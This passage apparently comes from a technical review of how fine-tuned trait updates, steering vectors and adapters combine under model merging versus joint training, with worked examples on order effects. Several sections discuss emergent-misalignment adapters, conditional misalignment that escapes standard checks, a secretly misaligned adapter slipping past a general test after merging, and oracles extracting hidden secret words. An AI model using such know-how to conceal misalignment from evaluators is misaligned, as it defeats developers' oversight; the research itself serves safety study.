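| Openness | 4.24 | 2.28 | 3.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.65 | 2.76 | 3.22 |
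| Extraversion | 2.80 | 1.35 | 2.75 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 2.60 | 3.60 |
| Neuroticism | 2.57 | 1.30 | 1.75 |

Subtracting the low-trait vectors lowered all five scores, although Sun and colleagues describe the result as an increase. For openness, the two subtractions changed the score by −1.96 and −0.80. If effects add, the subtractions share an effect of −1.38, and the trait effect is 0.58 in either direction. The shared effect is larger than the trait effect for all five traits. After subtraction, the models' answers began to include disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings". This suggests that the shared effect comes from the models talking less like a person, since a model that denies having feelings scores low on most traits.

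Fierro and Roger designed contrastive weight steering to cancel such a shared part. Five directions built this way might merge at higher strengths. Sun and colleagues suggest making the vectors perpendicular in future work.

A trait can also survive a merge with quite different training. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a model to play historical and fictional characters, then added personality vectors to it. The merge raised its Beethoven character's extraversion score from 2.4 to 3.9. When asked if he was ever shy, the character recalled a lonely childhood before the merge but said he was a genius after it. Vectors trained on English dialogues also worked in Korean and Chinese versions of Llama, though less evenly. In the Korean model, the high-extraversion vector raised the score from 3.15 to 4.44, while the low-extraversion vector lowered it only to 3.00. The merges with the role-playing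 and Korean models gave the personality vector more weight (1.4) than the other update (0.6).

### Rewarded soups

Developers often train values with a reward model, a network that scores answers the way human judges would. In 2023, before the personality experiments, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, merged models that they had trained on different rewards. They started from one fine-tuned version of LLaMA-7B and used reinforcement learning to train a separate copy for each reward. For news summaries, one reward model favored completeness and the other factual accuracy. They then averaged the weights in varying proportions:

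θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂ = θ₀ + (1 − λ)τ₁ + λτ₂

Moving λ from 0 to 1 traces a curve on a chart with one reward on each axis. A developer can train the two models once and choose the balance afterward.

The method depends on an inequality that Rame and colleagues state as a working hypothesis. For each reward R,

R(θ(λ)) ≥ (1 − λ)R(θ₁) + λR(θ₂)

So the merged model should do at least as well on each reward as the weighted average of the two separate models. This held in Rame and colleagues' language experiments, where the curves lay above the straight line between the two models. The curves also came close to those from training on weighted mixtures of the two rewards. The researchers measured the area that each curve failed to cover, so lower is better. This area was 0.367 for merging and 0.340 for mixed rewards on news summaries, and 1.176 and 1.186, respectively, on summaries of Reddit posts.

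These curves are weaker evidence for addition than they seem. Suppose that training for completeness raises the completeness score from 0 to 10, and that training for accuracy leaves it at 0. A halfway merge that scores 5 satisfies the inequality, but it keeps only half of the gain from training. The curves don't include θ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂, the model with both updates at full strength, so they can't show whether both values can keep their full strength together.

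A curve above the line doesn't show that the updates help each other, either, because rewards often rise quickly at first and then level off. If the completeness update alone gives 7 of its 10 points at half strength, the additive prediction for the halfway merge is 7, and the curve lies above the line even if the updates don't interact.

The rewards may also have been easy to combine. Outside the summarization tasks, the reward models differed in design, but they all scored whether an answer was adequate, so there was little conflict between the separate models. Rame and colleagues prove that their hypotheses approximately hold for quadratic rewards that curve along the same directions. This simplification is reasonable only if the fine-tuned weights stay close together. The result fits the additive view's emphasis on small updates, but it offers little evidence about values that require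 opposite answers.

### Steering vectors that nearly add

Steering vectors allow a cleaner test of whether traits add, but they involve no training, so the results concern how a model represents traits rather than what fine-tuning does to them. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Qwen2.5-7B for each end of each Big Five trait by prompting the model to show the trait and then to suppress it, and taking the difference between its average activations in the two cases. They then added two of these vectors at one layer and had a judge model score the answers from 0 to 100 for three traits.

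| Vectors added | Inventive | Nervous | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Inventive only | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| Nervous only | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| Additive prediction | 88.2 | 45.4 | 11.2 |
| Both, as measured | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |

The residual has a length of 0.7 and the predicted effect a length of 41.7, so the error is under 2% of the effect. The prediction was also accurate for carelessness, which neither vector targeted. Most of the change in carelessness came from the nervous vector, whose direction has a cosine similarity of 0.60 with carelessness. At double strength, the nervous vector raised nervousness by 83.8 points and carelessness by 15.4, so the side effect was 18% of the intended effect.

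The effects of the individual vectors were far from linear. The first unit of the nervous vector raised nervousness by 32.6 points, and the second raised it by another 51.2. The effects of two vectors can still add almost exactly, because only the cross term between the two changes makes their combined effect differ from the sum of their separate effects.

The pair Feng and colleagues chose was favorable because the inventive vector is nearly perpendicular to the other two. In another experiment, they held the outgoing vector fixed while varying the compassionate one. Extraversion moved by at most 1.2 points, but agreeableness itself moved by only 5 to 7 points because the model already scored about 90 out of 100 on it. Since the compassionate vector barely changed agreeableness, it was unlikely to change extraversion much.

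A model's starting point can also limit how far a trait rises. The self-interest vector raised the model's score for that trait only from 7.7 to 20.8, even at double strength, while the careless vector raised carelessness from 2.8 to 96.2. Feng and colleagues attribute the small increase in self-interest to safety training. A trait that is weak in a combination may therefore have been weak alone.

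### Related and opposed traits

Many trait directions are not perpendicular. Feng and colleagues found a cosine of 0.75 between calm and dependable, 0.64 between outgoing and careless, and −0.71 between calm and careless. They think these links reflect stereotypes in the training text, where calm people tend to be reliable. The links are consistent with the persona view's claim that traits occur in groups.

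In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), Bhandari, Fay and colleagues found a similar overlap in four models. Three principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, explained 93 to 96% of the variation among the five trait directions. If the five directions were perpendicular and of equal length, three components would explain 60%, or 75% if the analysis first subtracted their average. A developer who combines the five vectors can therefore adjust only about three things independently. Bhandari and colleagues argue that the shared subspace makes it possible to combine traits, but they report steering only one trait at a time.

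Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, prove a theorem about how such overlaps affect a combination. They assume that each vector alone brings out its trait almost fully, and that a trait's score rises in proportion to movement along its direction, apart from a small error. The first vector has strength 1 and the second has strength λ. If both vectors have length 1 and ρ is the cosine between them, the movement along each trait's direction is

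first trait: 1 + λρ

second trait: λ + ρ

Each trait needs a movement of at least 1 for full expression. If the traits are perpendicular, ρ is 0 and λ = 1 is enough. If they are aligned with ρ = 0.5, then λ = 0.5 is enough, because the first vector already supplies half the movement the second trait needs. If they are opposed with ρ = −0.5, no value of λ fully expresses both. At λ = 1 each trait gets half the movement it needs, and at λ = 1.5 the second trait gets all the movement it needs but the first gets only a quarter. By this calculation, calm and careless at equal strength would each keep about 29% of their movement.

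The result for opposed traits depends on the theorem fixing the first vector at strength 1. With ρ = −0.5, doubling both vectors moves each trait by exactly 1. But larger vectors leave the range in which scores rise linearly, and they are more likely to damage the text. The loss is also additive, since each vector lowers the other trait by the same amount as it does alone.

Ma and colleagues extend the idea to fine-tuning by assuming that a weight update shifts activations mainly along its trait's direction. Soligo and colleagues showed with rank-1 misalignment adapters that this isn't always true.

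Perpendicular directions also don't guarantee separate effects on behavior, according to a 2026 study by Bhandari and others cited in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (Zai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Zai and colleagues scored more than 2,100 role-played characters on eight styles of thinking, such as exploring possibilities or checking logic. For a pair of styles, they extracted a joint direction by comparing the characters with the highest and lowest combined scores. They then tried to rebuild this joint direction from the two single-style directions.

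In twelve such tests, the matching single directions approximated the joint direction better than unrelated ones did, but they left a substantial part of it unexplained. On the persona view, the remainder would reflect features of characters who have both traits, such as a mentor who is both warm and candid. It could also be noise, because each direction came from only ten high-scoring and ten low-scoring characters, who surely differed in many other ways. Zai and colleagues leave open whether the remainder affects behavior.

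### The right layer and the right strength

Vectors sometimes fail to combine because of the layer and strength at which developers apply them. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, cite a 2024 study by van der Weij and others in which summing several vectors into one mostly failed. They suspected that each vector needs its own layer and strength. In four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, vectors that changed the output language worked best in early layers, and those that shortened answers did so in middle layers.

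With the language and conciseness vectors each at its own best setting, the models gave answers that were both short and in the target language. Adding a third vector, which made the models comply with harmful requests, worked only partly. Kang and colleagues found that the language and conciseness directions were closer to perpendicular in earlier layers than in later ones, where combining them was less reliable. They scored combinations with a harmonic mean, which is low if any goal fails. The score measures whether all the traits appeared, but not whether their strengths matched the sum of the separate effects.

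A month later, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger test in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*. They paired nine languages with fourteen behaviors, including formality, humor and refusal, in nine models, and applied the vectors at every layer. They compared constant strengths with gates, which are small trained functions that set each vector's strength based on the model's current activations.

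| How the strengths are set | Average score for pairs |
|---|---|
| Constant, chosen separately for each vector | 49.6 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Second gate trained with the first in place | 78.3 |
| Gates trained together | 82.5 |
| Prompt only, no steering | 72.4 |

All four steering methods used the same directions, so the 33-point gap between constant strengths and gates trained together comes from differences in strength, not from conflicts between directions. Gates trained separately scored 18 points lower than gates trained together because each had learned to respond to activations that the other vector had not altered. Separately trained weight updates have the same weakness.

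Constant vectors also reduced accuracy more together than the sum of their separate effects. In two Llama models, accuracy on general-knowledge and reasoning tests averaged 70.7% without steering, 62.3% with one constant vector and 41.6% with two. Doubling the average loss from one vector would give about 54%, roughly 12 points higher than the actual result. With jointly trained gates, accuracy was 63.9%.

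This seems to conflict with the nearly exact sums that Feng and colleagues found, but they added vectors of moderate strength at a single layer. Vectors added at every layer can interact in many more places. A fine-tune also changes many layers, so merged updates probably behave more like these vectors, which makes the strength of the updates especially important.

### When traits keep their strength

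Traits are most likely to keep their strength when their directions are close to perpendicular, the changes are moderate, and the original model can still shift further on each trait. Opposed traits partly cancel, but a developer can predict much of that loss from their separate effects. Losses from high total strength are harder to predict, because a shared part of the updates can build up or small interactions can compound.

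The companion chatbot's warmth and candor updates would not be easy to merge. Both would come from chat data, so they probably share a large part, and they conflict when a user states something false. The developer could reduce the shared part by also training a cold version and an evasive version, then merging only the difference between warm and cold and the difference between candid and evasive. The conflict over false claims would remain.

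## Does merging give what joint training gives?

Joint training on the warm and the candid replies can correct for conflicts between the two traits, which merging can't do. But joint training doesn't reliably outperform merging on the skills and values that the training data target, and merging sometimes does better. The two methods differ more in their effects on behaviors that the data don't target.

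### Data mixing against merging

Two studies of small text-reading models reached opposite results. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) compared merges of four specialist models with one model trained on all their data. The best merge that preserved general accuracy without tuning on the test items (a TIES merge) kept 64% of the specialists' skill. The jointly trained model reached about 120%, because it could learn from all four specialists' examples. In *Climate-ModernBERT* (2026), a merge of models trained on three different sources of text averaged 76.3 out of 100, 1.7 points above joint training on the same texts. Joint training was narrowly ahead on three tasks, and the merge's largest gains were on two others.

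In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared merging with joint training for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to prefer the better of two answers. For merging, they trained five models, each on data annotated for one or two of these values. For joint training, they weighted or filtered the combined data in three ways. The table shows the average relative improvement over the original model across the three values.

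| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Best data mixture | +10.2% | +1.5% |
| Weight average | +7.4% | 0.0% |
| Task arithmetic | +2.8% | +0.6% |
| TIES | +0.5% | +1.0% |
| TSVM | +13.0% | +2.5% |
| RESM | +15.0% | +3.4% |

TSVM splits each update into its main directions and makes the directions from different models perpendicular before adding them. RESM is Yang and colleagues' own refinement of TSVM. Yang and colleagues conclude that merging is better, but they compared thirteen merging rules with only three data mixtures. On each of the two models, four rules beat the best mixture, but only TSVM and RESM did so on both. Hitit and colleagues found that methods that rearrange the main directions made their merged models worse, so the ranking of merging rules probably depends on the models too.

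More than three quarters of RESM's total improvement in Llama came from one test, OR-Bench, which measures how a model handles refusals and counts toward the harmlessness average. RESM raised the OR-Bench score from 27.0 to 69.3, while the score on the other harmlessness test fell slightly, from 91.2 to 89.9. A single model trained only on the helpfulness and harmlessness data improved by 9.7%, almost as much as the best mixture of all the data. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that merging balances three values better than joint training does.

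A merge can still help a developer plan joint training. *Merge to Mix* (2025) proposes fine-tuning one model per data set and using merges of these models to choose which data sets to combine. This avoids training a model on every candidate mixture. It requires only that mixtures that do well as merges also tend to do well in joint training, even if the scores differ. *MergeMix* (2026) tested the idea with math and code. It compared merges at nine ratios with models trained on the same ratios of data, using 25 billion tokens (word fragments) for each, and found that the two methods ranked the ratios similarly.

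### Two adapters with the same side effect

All of these scores measure what the training data was meant to teach. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, studied side effects. They used adapters that Turner and colleagues had trained on bad medical advice and on risky financial advice. Each adapter causes harmful answers in its own field, and both cause the broader harm of emergent misalignment. When the two are merged, only one adapter contributes to each narrow harm, but both contribute to emergent misalignment.

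They took a weighted average of the two updates:

ΔW(λ) = (1 − λ)ΔW₁ + λΔW₂

For comparison, they replaced the second adapter with a benign one, trained on an unrelated task and scaled to the same size. The table shows how much broad misalignment was left, as a percentage of the weighted average of the two adapters' own rates when the partner was misaligned, and of the original adapter's rate when the partner was benign.

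| Model and partner | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, misaligned partner | 89% | 84% | 96% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, benign partner | 78% | 51% | 10% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, misaligned partner | 92% | 86% | 83% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, benign partner | 77% | 30% | 5% | 1% |

Over the whole range they tested, up to λ = 0.6, the merge of two misaligned adapters kept 83 to 96%.

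The merged model kept more than 90% of the broad misalignment, which seems too much to explain by simple averaging, in which a merge keeps whatever its parts share. Each adapter has only half its strength in an equal mix, and half an adapter does very little by itself. In another experiment, Zhou and Rodolà deleted a random half of the entries in an adapter's update, which on average halves its strength. This left only 1% of the broad misalignment in either model. If both adapters had so small an effect at half strength, adding the two rates would predict that the merged model keeps about 2%. The correct prediction is higher by an unknown amount, because the financial adapters lose their effect later than the medical ones as they weaken.

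A likely explanation is that the two updates push the model's activations in nearly the same direction, and that misaligned answers become common only after a fairly strong push. Two half-strength pushes would then add up to one at full strength. The updates' effects on the activations would be additive, but their effects on the rate of misaligned answers would be far from additive.

### A subspace that exists before the training

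Nadaf studied the same medical and financial adapters in the same Qwen model, along with one for extreme sports, and found evidence for a shared direction. The three adapters shifted the activations in directions with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters.

Nadaf also looked for this structure in the original model, before any harmful fine-tuning. The model first answered under a neutral instruction. Nadaf then ran that answer through the model twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. The answer was identical both times, so the difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. For each of four domains, Nadaf kept the four main directions of this difference, out of a possible 5,120.

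The four sets of directions had an average overlap of 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 expected by chance. Nadaf calls what they share a persona subspace. It is mostly distinct from writing style, since its overlap with a subspace built the same way from differences in style was only 0.18.

To test this subspace's role, Nadaf removed it from the model's activations, as Soligo and colleagues had done with a single direction. After normal fine-tuning on bad advice, the model gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time across 83 prompts. The rate was 0.0% when the subspace was removed throughout fine-tuning, and 27.5% when a random subspace of the same rank was removed instead.

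In the reverse test, Nadaf added the persona directions to the original model, which had no harmful training. As the strength increased, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while at least 98% of answers remained coherent. A random vector of the same length had no such effect. The explanation of Zhou and Rodolà's merges requires this pattern of a slow start followed by a steep rise.

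A serious weakness of the removal test is that removing the subspace also eliminated the narrow bad advice the model was supposed to learn. Nadaf therefore can't tell whether the intervention removed misalignment or the ability to represent a bad character at all. Removing the subspace only after fine-tuning, while the model was answering, prevented just 36% of the misalignment, so mechanisms outside the subspace may produce much of the behavior once the model has learned it. All of these results come from one model.

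### With a benign partner, the broad harm fades first

Zhou and Rodolà's benign merges also weakened the narrow harm, but more slowly than the broad misalignment. In Qwen with the medical adapter, a merge at λ = 0.4 kept 10% of the broad misalignment and 37% of the misalignment on medical questions. Across four adapters and seven mixing weights, the narrow behavior survived significantly better in 22 of the 28 cases, and the broad behavior in none. The pattern also held in Llama with two other benign partners, one trained on mathematics and one on retrieval. It held under different judge cutoffs for what counts as misaligned or coherent, too.

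The merging rule also mattered. At λ = 0.2 in Qwen, plain averaging kept 55% of the broad misalignment and 70% of the narrow harm, while TIES kept 26% and 50%. DARE kept about as much as averaging. Rules designed to reduce interference may therefore be better at removing an unwanted behavior than at preserving a wanted one, at least when only one adapter has the behavior.

Zhou and Rodolà think the narrow behavior is more redundant than the broad one, meaning that more of the update's weights can produce it independently. As evidence, they deleted random entries from the update without merging anything, and the narrow behavior survived better in all 30 comparisons.

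The gap could also come from measuring retention as a percentage of a rate. Suppose an adapter raises narrow harm from 1% to 90% and broad harm from 1% to 40%, and a merge removes 30% of each shift in log-odds. The narrow rate falls from 90% to 54%, retaining 60% of its value, while the broad rate falls from 40% to 16%, retaining 40%. The merge has weakened both behaviors by the same proportion, but the broad one appears more fragile because its rate was lower before the merge. Changing the judge's cutoffs doesn't rule this out. Comparing the shifts in log-odds would be a better test.

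The order in which the harms disappear matters to a developer, whatever the cause. Some partner adapters remove both harms. When Zhou and Rodolà merged adapters without scaling the partner to match the other's size, a 10% share of the retrieval adapter eliminated the broad and narrow misalignment together. With the mathematics adapter, also unscaled, the broad misalignment again faded first.

### An ability that only joint training produced

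The clearest difference between merging and joint training appears in activation oracles, which are language models with adapters that let them read another model's activations and answer questions about them. Zhou and Rodolà compared three published adapters. One was trained to classify activations, another to answer questions about the system prompt behind them, and a third to do both. As a useful side effect, an oracle can sometimes discover a secret word that another model has learned to hide, although none of the oracles was trained to do this.

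The jointly trained oracle found the secret word in 23.7% of cases. Neither single-task oracle exceeded 9.5%, and the merges scored between 6.2% and 12.6%. The original model scored zero on these prompts because Zhou and Rodolà excluded those where it revealed the word. Adding the two single-task scores therefore predicts at most 19%, which is below the joint oracle's score. Merging kept 84% of the joint oracle's above-chance performance on classification, but only 53% on finding secret words.

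The geometry of the updates offers a reason. Every weighted sum

αΔW_class + βΔW_question

lies in the plane spanned by the two single-task updates. Zhou and Rodolà chose α and β to bring this sum as close as possible to the joint update. The best sum accounted for 37% of the joint update's squared length in Qwen3-8B and 30% in Gemma-2-9B. Choosing separate values of α and β for each part of the network raised these shares only to 40% and 33%. In Qwen, the part outside the plane is about 79% as long as the whole joint update, since √0.63 ≈ 0.79. The two single-task updates are nearly perpendicular, so Zhou and Rodolà blame the loss on the limited reach of merging and not on conflict between the updates.

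When the two parts of the joint update were tested separately, the part in the plane scored 9.7% and the part outside it scored 0%, but together they scored 23.7%. The score rose almost linearly as the outside part was gradually restored. The outside part adds 14 points only when the other part is present, so the effects on behavior are not additive here, even though the weights are.

The geometry is less conclusive than the scores. Two joint training runs would probably also produce somewhat different updates, and without a second run nobody can tell how much the ability depends on the part of the joint update outside the plane. Squared length is a poor guide to ability, since merges kept most of the classification skill even though, by that measure, they reached little more than a third of the joint update. TIES did no better, although it can leave the plane because it drops individual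 entries.

The jointly trained oracle also had a larger and more varied training set. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that more data and more diverse data each improved performance on new kinds of tasks. Some of the jointly trained oracle's advantage may therefore come from the larger training set rather than from learning the two tasks together. Training a single-task oracle on the same number of examples would help separate the two explanations.

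### One budget of bad data over four domains

Nadaf compared merging with joint training for emergent misalignment. The joint training run used one model and a mixture of bad data from four domains. For merging, Nadaf trained four models on one domain each, with as much data as that domain had in the mixture, and added their adapters together. Both approaches used 230,447 tokens of bad data in total.

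The main measure, which Nadaf chose before the experiment, was how much training raised the log-probability of harmful continuations on unrelated prompts. A second measure covered harmless continuations of the same prompts, and the full margin is the main measure minus the second.

| Change from the original model | Harmful continuations | Harmless continuations | Full margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | +128.2 | +83.9 | +44.3 |
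| Merge of four adapters | +115.6 | +62.1 | +53.5 |
| Joint training minus merge | +12.6 | +21.8 | −9.2 |

Joint training had a larger effect than the merge on the main measure, with an uncertainty interval for the difference of 9.3 to 16.0. On the full margin, the merged model leaned further toward harmful continuations, because joint training raised the probability of harmless ones even more. Nadaf hasn't identified why the harmless continuations became more likely.

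Most of the change had little to do with harmful content. A mixture of benign data, matched for size and number of domains, raised the probability of harmful continuations by 115.2, almost exactly as much as the merge did. Joint training on bad data raised it by 13.0 more than the benign mixture. In this comparison, the full margin also showed an excess, though a smaller one of 6.3.

Nadaf concludes that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more domains makes misalignment worse, but the judge's ratings don't confirm this. The model trained on four domains gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, compared with an average of 15.4% for the single-domain models, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). A mixture of only code and financial data led to misaligned answers 41.0% of the time. The interaction on the main measure was also well below the threshold Nadaf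 had set in advance for a substantial effect. The ratings did differ clearly between bad and benign data, since the benign mixture led to misaligned answers only 1.0% of the time.

These results, together with the merges of medical and financial adapters, suggest that joint training is little or no better than merging at producing a side effect that each part already produces. The oracles are different because neither single-task adapter could do much of what the joint one could.

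### Behaviors that seem to appear only after merging

Zhou and Rodolà conclude that merging can't create an ability that is weak in both parts and strong only after joint training. Their experiments show this for one pair of adapters and the merges they tried. An earlier study, *LoRA Soups* (Prabhakar, Li and colleagues, 2024), may be a counterexample. It trained one adapter on math and another on code, then tested them on GSM-Hard, a set of math problems with large numbers. The models had to write a short program that computes each answer, so they needed both skills.

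| | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Original model | 5.9% |
| Code adapter | 8.0% |
| Math adapter | 14.2% |
| Additive prediction | 16.3% |
| Joint training | 18.8% |
| Merged adapters | 21.1% |

The merge beat the additive prediction by 4.8 points and also did better than joint training. With 1,319 problems, the standard error of that 4.8-point gap is about 1.8 points if the errors are independent. Prabhakar and colleagues observed that the jointly trained model sometimes failed to write code, while the merged models nearly always wrote it. They used a small sample of both training sets to learn how strongly to weight each adapter in each layer, so their method wasn't pure arithmetic, and a fixed equal weighting did worse.

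They argue that the merged model solved at least 5% of the problems by combining knowledge from both adapters, because neither adapter alone could solve them. This argument assumes that each adapter still solves every problem the original model solved. Without that assumption, the two adapters could between them solve up to 22.2% of the problems, more than the merged model did. The merged score is higher than the sum predicts, but it doesn't prove that the merged model solved any problem that neither adapter could.

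The counterexample is still plausible, because a task that needs two skills can benefit more from both than from either alone. But merging three adapters did worse than joint training in a different test, where the models had to handle new prompt formats.

Joint training doesn't always create a missing ability either. Chen and colleagues found that merged adapters couldn't combine a fact about someone's spouse with a fact about where the spouse lives. When they trained a single adapter on both sets of facts, it also failed in the smallest model (3 billion parameters), scoring 0% on the combined questions, so the failure in that model wasn't specific to merging.

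Zou (2026), in *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces*, describes what looks like another case of creation. Zou trained two adapters for Qwen3-14B, one on medical text and one on medical instructions with answers, and merged them as

W = W₀ + αΔW_text + (1 − α)ΔW_instructions

The prompts included an instruction not to show reasoning. As α increased, the merged model began to write out its reasoning anyway, with markers such as "Step 1". Zou reports 3 to 15 times as many of these traces as with the instruction adapter alone.

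However, Zou calculated this increase at α = 1, where only the text adapter is active, so that adapter already showed the behavior before any merging. Related models also show it without any adapter. The untuned Qwen3-8B wrote reasoning traces in 64 to 72% of its answers under the strictest prohibition, but in only 1 to 2% under a milder instruction. Zou acknowledges that the medical training data may also have contained such traces.

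In this case, merging appears to have weakened the instruction adapter's suppression of an existing habit. This doesn't contradict Zhou and Rodolà's claim. Only a mixture that showed more traces than either adapter alone would do that, and Zou gives no rates for the mixtures in between. A developer who merges an adapter trained to hold back some behavior, such as one trained to refuse harmful requests, has reason to expect a similar problem, since the other adapter may weaken the restraint without weakening the underlying behavior.

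### Passing a check for broad misalignment

Suppose a developer merges several public adapters, one of which was secretly trained on bad medical advice, and then tests the merged model for misaligned answers to general questions. If the adapter alone gave misaligned answers to 30% of these questions, and the merge keeps 10% of this effect, the merged model's rate is 3%. A developer who checked 50 independent answers would find no misaligned ones about one time in five. On medical questions, the model could still have more than a third of the adapter's misalignment.

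By testing each adapter before merging, the developer would catch this one but still couldn't predict how the merged model will behave. In an equal mix, the same adapter's broad misalignment almost disappears if the other adapter is benign and remains almost unchanged if the other is misaligned.

Joint training can also hide misalignment from a general check. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, the rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When instructed to write its answers as Python strings, a format that resembles the training data, the model gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with 20% insecure code in the training mix and 25.0% with 90%.

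They found the same pattern with recipes. In one data set, a fifth of the recipes were for fish dishes and contained poison, and the rest were harmless. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, and 4.3% of the time when the user wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry.

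Zhou and Rodolà measured narrow harm in much the same way. Their medical questions are versions of the general ones, with a doctor who wants to make a quick buck or a bored person in a hospital. Their merged models may therefore retain a broadly harmful character that now appears mainly in medical settings, not just a tendency to give bad medical advice. This would fit the persona view if characters depend on context.

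A developer therefore needs to test a merged or jointly trained model in settings that resemble each part's training data, as well as on general questions. This is harder for merged public adapters, because the developer may not know what data they were trained on.

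## How far do changes add, and does training order matter?

Merging two models adds their weight changes exactly, so if the effects on behavior don't add, the cause is the network's nonlinearity. In sequential training, the weight changes don't add exactly either, because the second update starts from a changed model. Both errors are second-order, meaning they shrink faster than the changes do. They depend on different second derivatives, so one can be large while the other is small.

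### One step on each task

A training step moves the weights against the gradient g, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. With step size η, a step on task A takes the weights from θ₀ to θ₀ − ηg_A. The next step, on task B, uses B's gradient at the new position, which is approximately

g_B − ηH_B g_A

H_B is the matrix of second derivatives of B's loss, and it records how B's gradient changes as the weights move. All the symbols in this expression refer to values at θ₀. The two orders therefore end at

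θ(A then B) ≈ θ₀ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_B g_A

θ(B then A) ≈ θ₀ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_A g_B

Without the last terms, both lines give the result of computing the two steps at θ₀ and adding them, as a merge does. Subtracting the lines leaves the order effect:

θ(A then B) − θ(B then A) ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

The expression in brackets is called a Lie bracket. Sweeney (2026) gives a full proof in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* and shows that the formula's error shrinks with the cube of the step size.

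For example, suppose a model has only two weights, x and y, and the losses are L_A = (x + y)²/2 and L_B = (x − 3)²/2. Training starts at (1, 1) with a step size of 0.1. The gradients at that point are g_A = (2, 2) and g_B = (−2, 0).

| | Weights (x, y) | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Step on A only | (0.80, 0.80) | 1.28 | 2.42 |
| Step on B only | (1.20, 1.00) | 2.42 | 1.62 |
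| Both steps added | (1.00, 0.80) | 1.62 | 2.00 |
| A then B | (1.02, 0.80) | 1.66 | 1.96 |
| B then A | (0.98, 0.78) | 1.55 | 2.04 |

The step on A lowers x to 0.8, which is farther from B's target of 3, so the following step on B moves x by 0.22 instead of 0.20. The final points for the two orders differ by (0.04, 0.02). The formula gives the same difference, since H_B g_A is (2, 0) and H_A g_B is (−2, −2), which makes the bracket (4, 2), and this is multiplied by 0.01. Here each task ends with a lower loss when its step comes last, but that isn't always the case.

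The row for both steps added shows how the additive prediction fails for a merged model. The step on A alone lowers A's loss by 0.72 and the step on B alone raises it by 0.42, so the additive prediction for A's loss is 1.70. The merged model's loss on A is 1.62. The gap of −0.08 is the cross term that the first-order argument for addition leaves out. Swapping A and B reverses the sign of the bracket but leaves the cross term unchanged.

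### Nine models around one trained point

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, measured how far changes add and how much training order matters in nine language models with 82 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained a LoRA adapter for each model on a mixture of five tasks, including sentiment, yes/no questions and grade-school science, then made small changes to each trained adapter. They fixed the tests and pass marks in advance and held back three models until the end.

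Single updates were easy to predict. If the loss is linear along a direction, equal steps forward and back change it by equal and opposite amounts. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko counted a step along the gradient as predictable if the curved part of the response was less than 10% of the linear part. In all nine models, the median result met this standard for steps up to length 0.01, the longest in the main test. Longer steps in three of the models eventually left the linear range, at a length that depended heavily on the task.

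To test addition, they fine-tuned each model for 40 steps on one task at a time, scaled two of the resulting updates by a factor α, and applied them together. With h for the change in the model's activations, the error was

‖h(both) − h(A) − h(B)‖ / (‖h(A)‖ + ‖h(B)‖)

At α = 0.3, the error stayed below the limit of 0.15 in all nine models. At full strength, it ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 and exceeded the limit in four models, including both with 7 billion parameters. The error grew roughly in proportion to α, as it should if a cross term causes it.

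Part of the error came from summing the thin LoRA matrices separately instead of summing their products. Summing the products lowered the median error from 0.180 to 0.131, but four of the five models that failed in this rerun still failed. Most of the problem therefore comes from the network's nonlinearity.

The limit of 0.3 resembles the scaling factors of 0.3 to 0.5 that often worked best for Ilharco and colleagues, but it isn't a general rule. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko measured one layer's average activation on 16 sentiment prompts, for a short fine-tune of 40 steps. An update from longer training could exceed the same level of error at a smaller fraction of its full strength.

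### When order starts to matter

For order effects, they took one gradient step on each of two tasks and measured how far apart the two orders ended, relative to the distance traveled. To leading order this ratio is ηκ, where

κ = ‖H_B g_A − H_A g_B‖ / ‖g_A + g_B‖

In the two-weight example, κ is 2.24, so a step size of 0.1 should make the endpoints differ by about 22% of the distance traveled, which matches the actual difference. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko define the onset of order dependence as the step size at which the difference reaches 10%. That step size should be about 0.10/κ.

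Across seven models and three pairs of tasks, the onsets ranged from 0.000017 to 0.05, a more than thousandfold difference. Two models were excluded because they failed a numerical check. Within one model, the onset could differ by a factor of about 15 between pairs of tasks. In 15 of 41 cases, training order already mattered at distances where single updates were still predictable. A developer who checks that two fine-tunes are each well behaved therefore learns little about whether their order matters.

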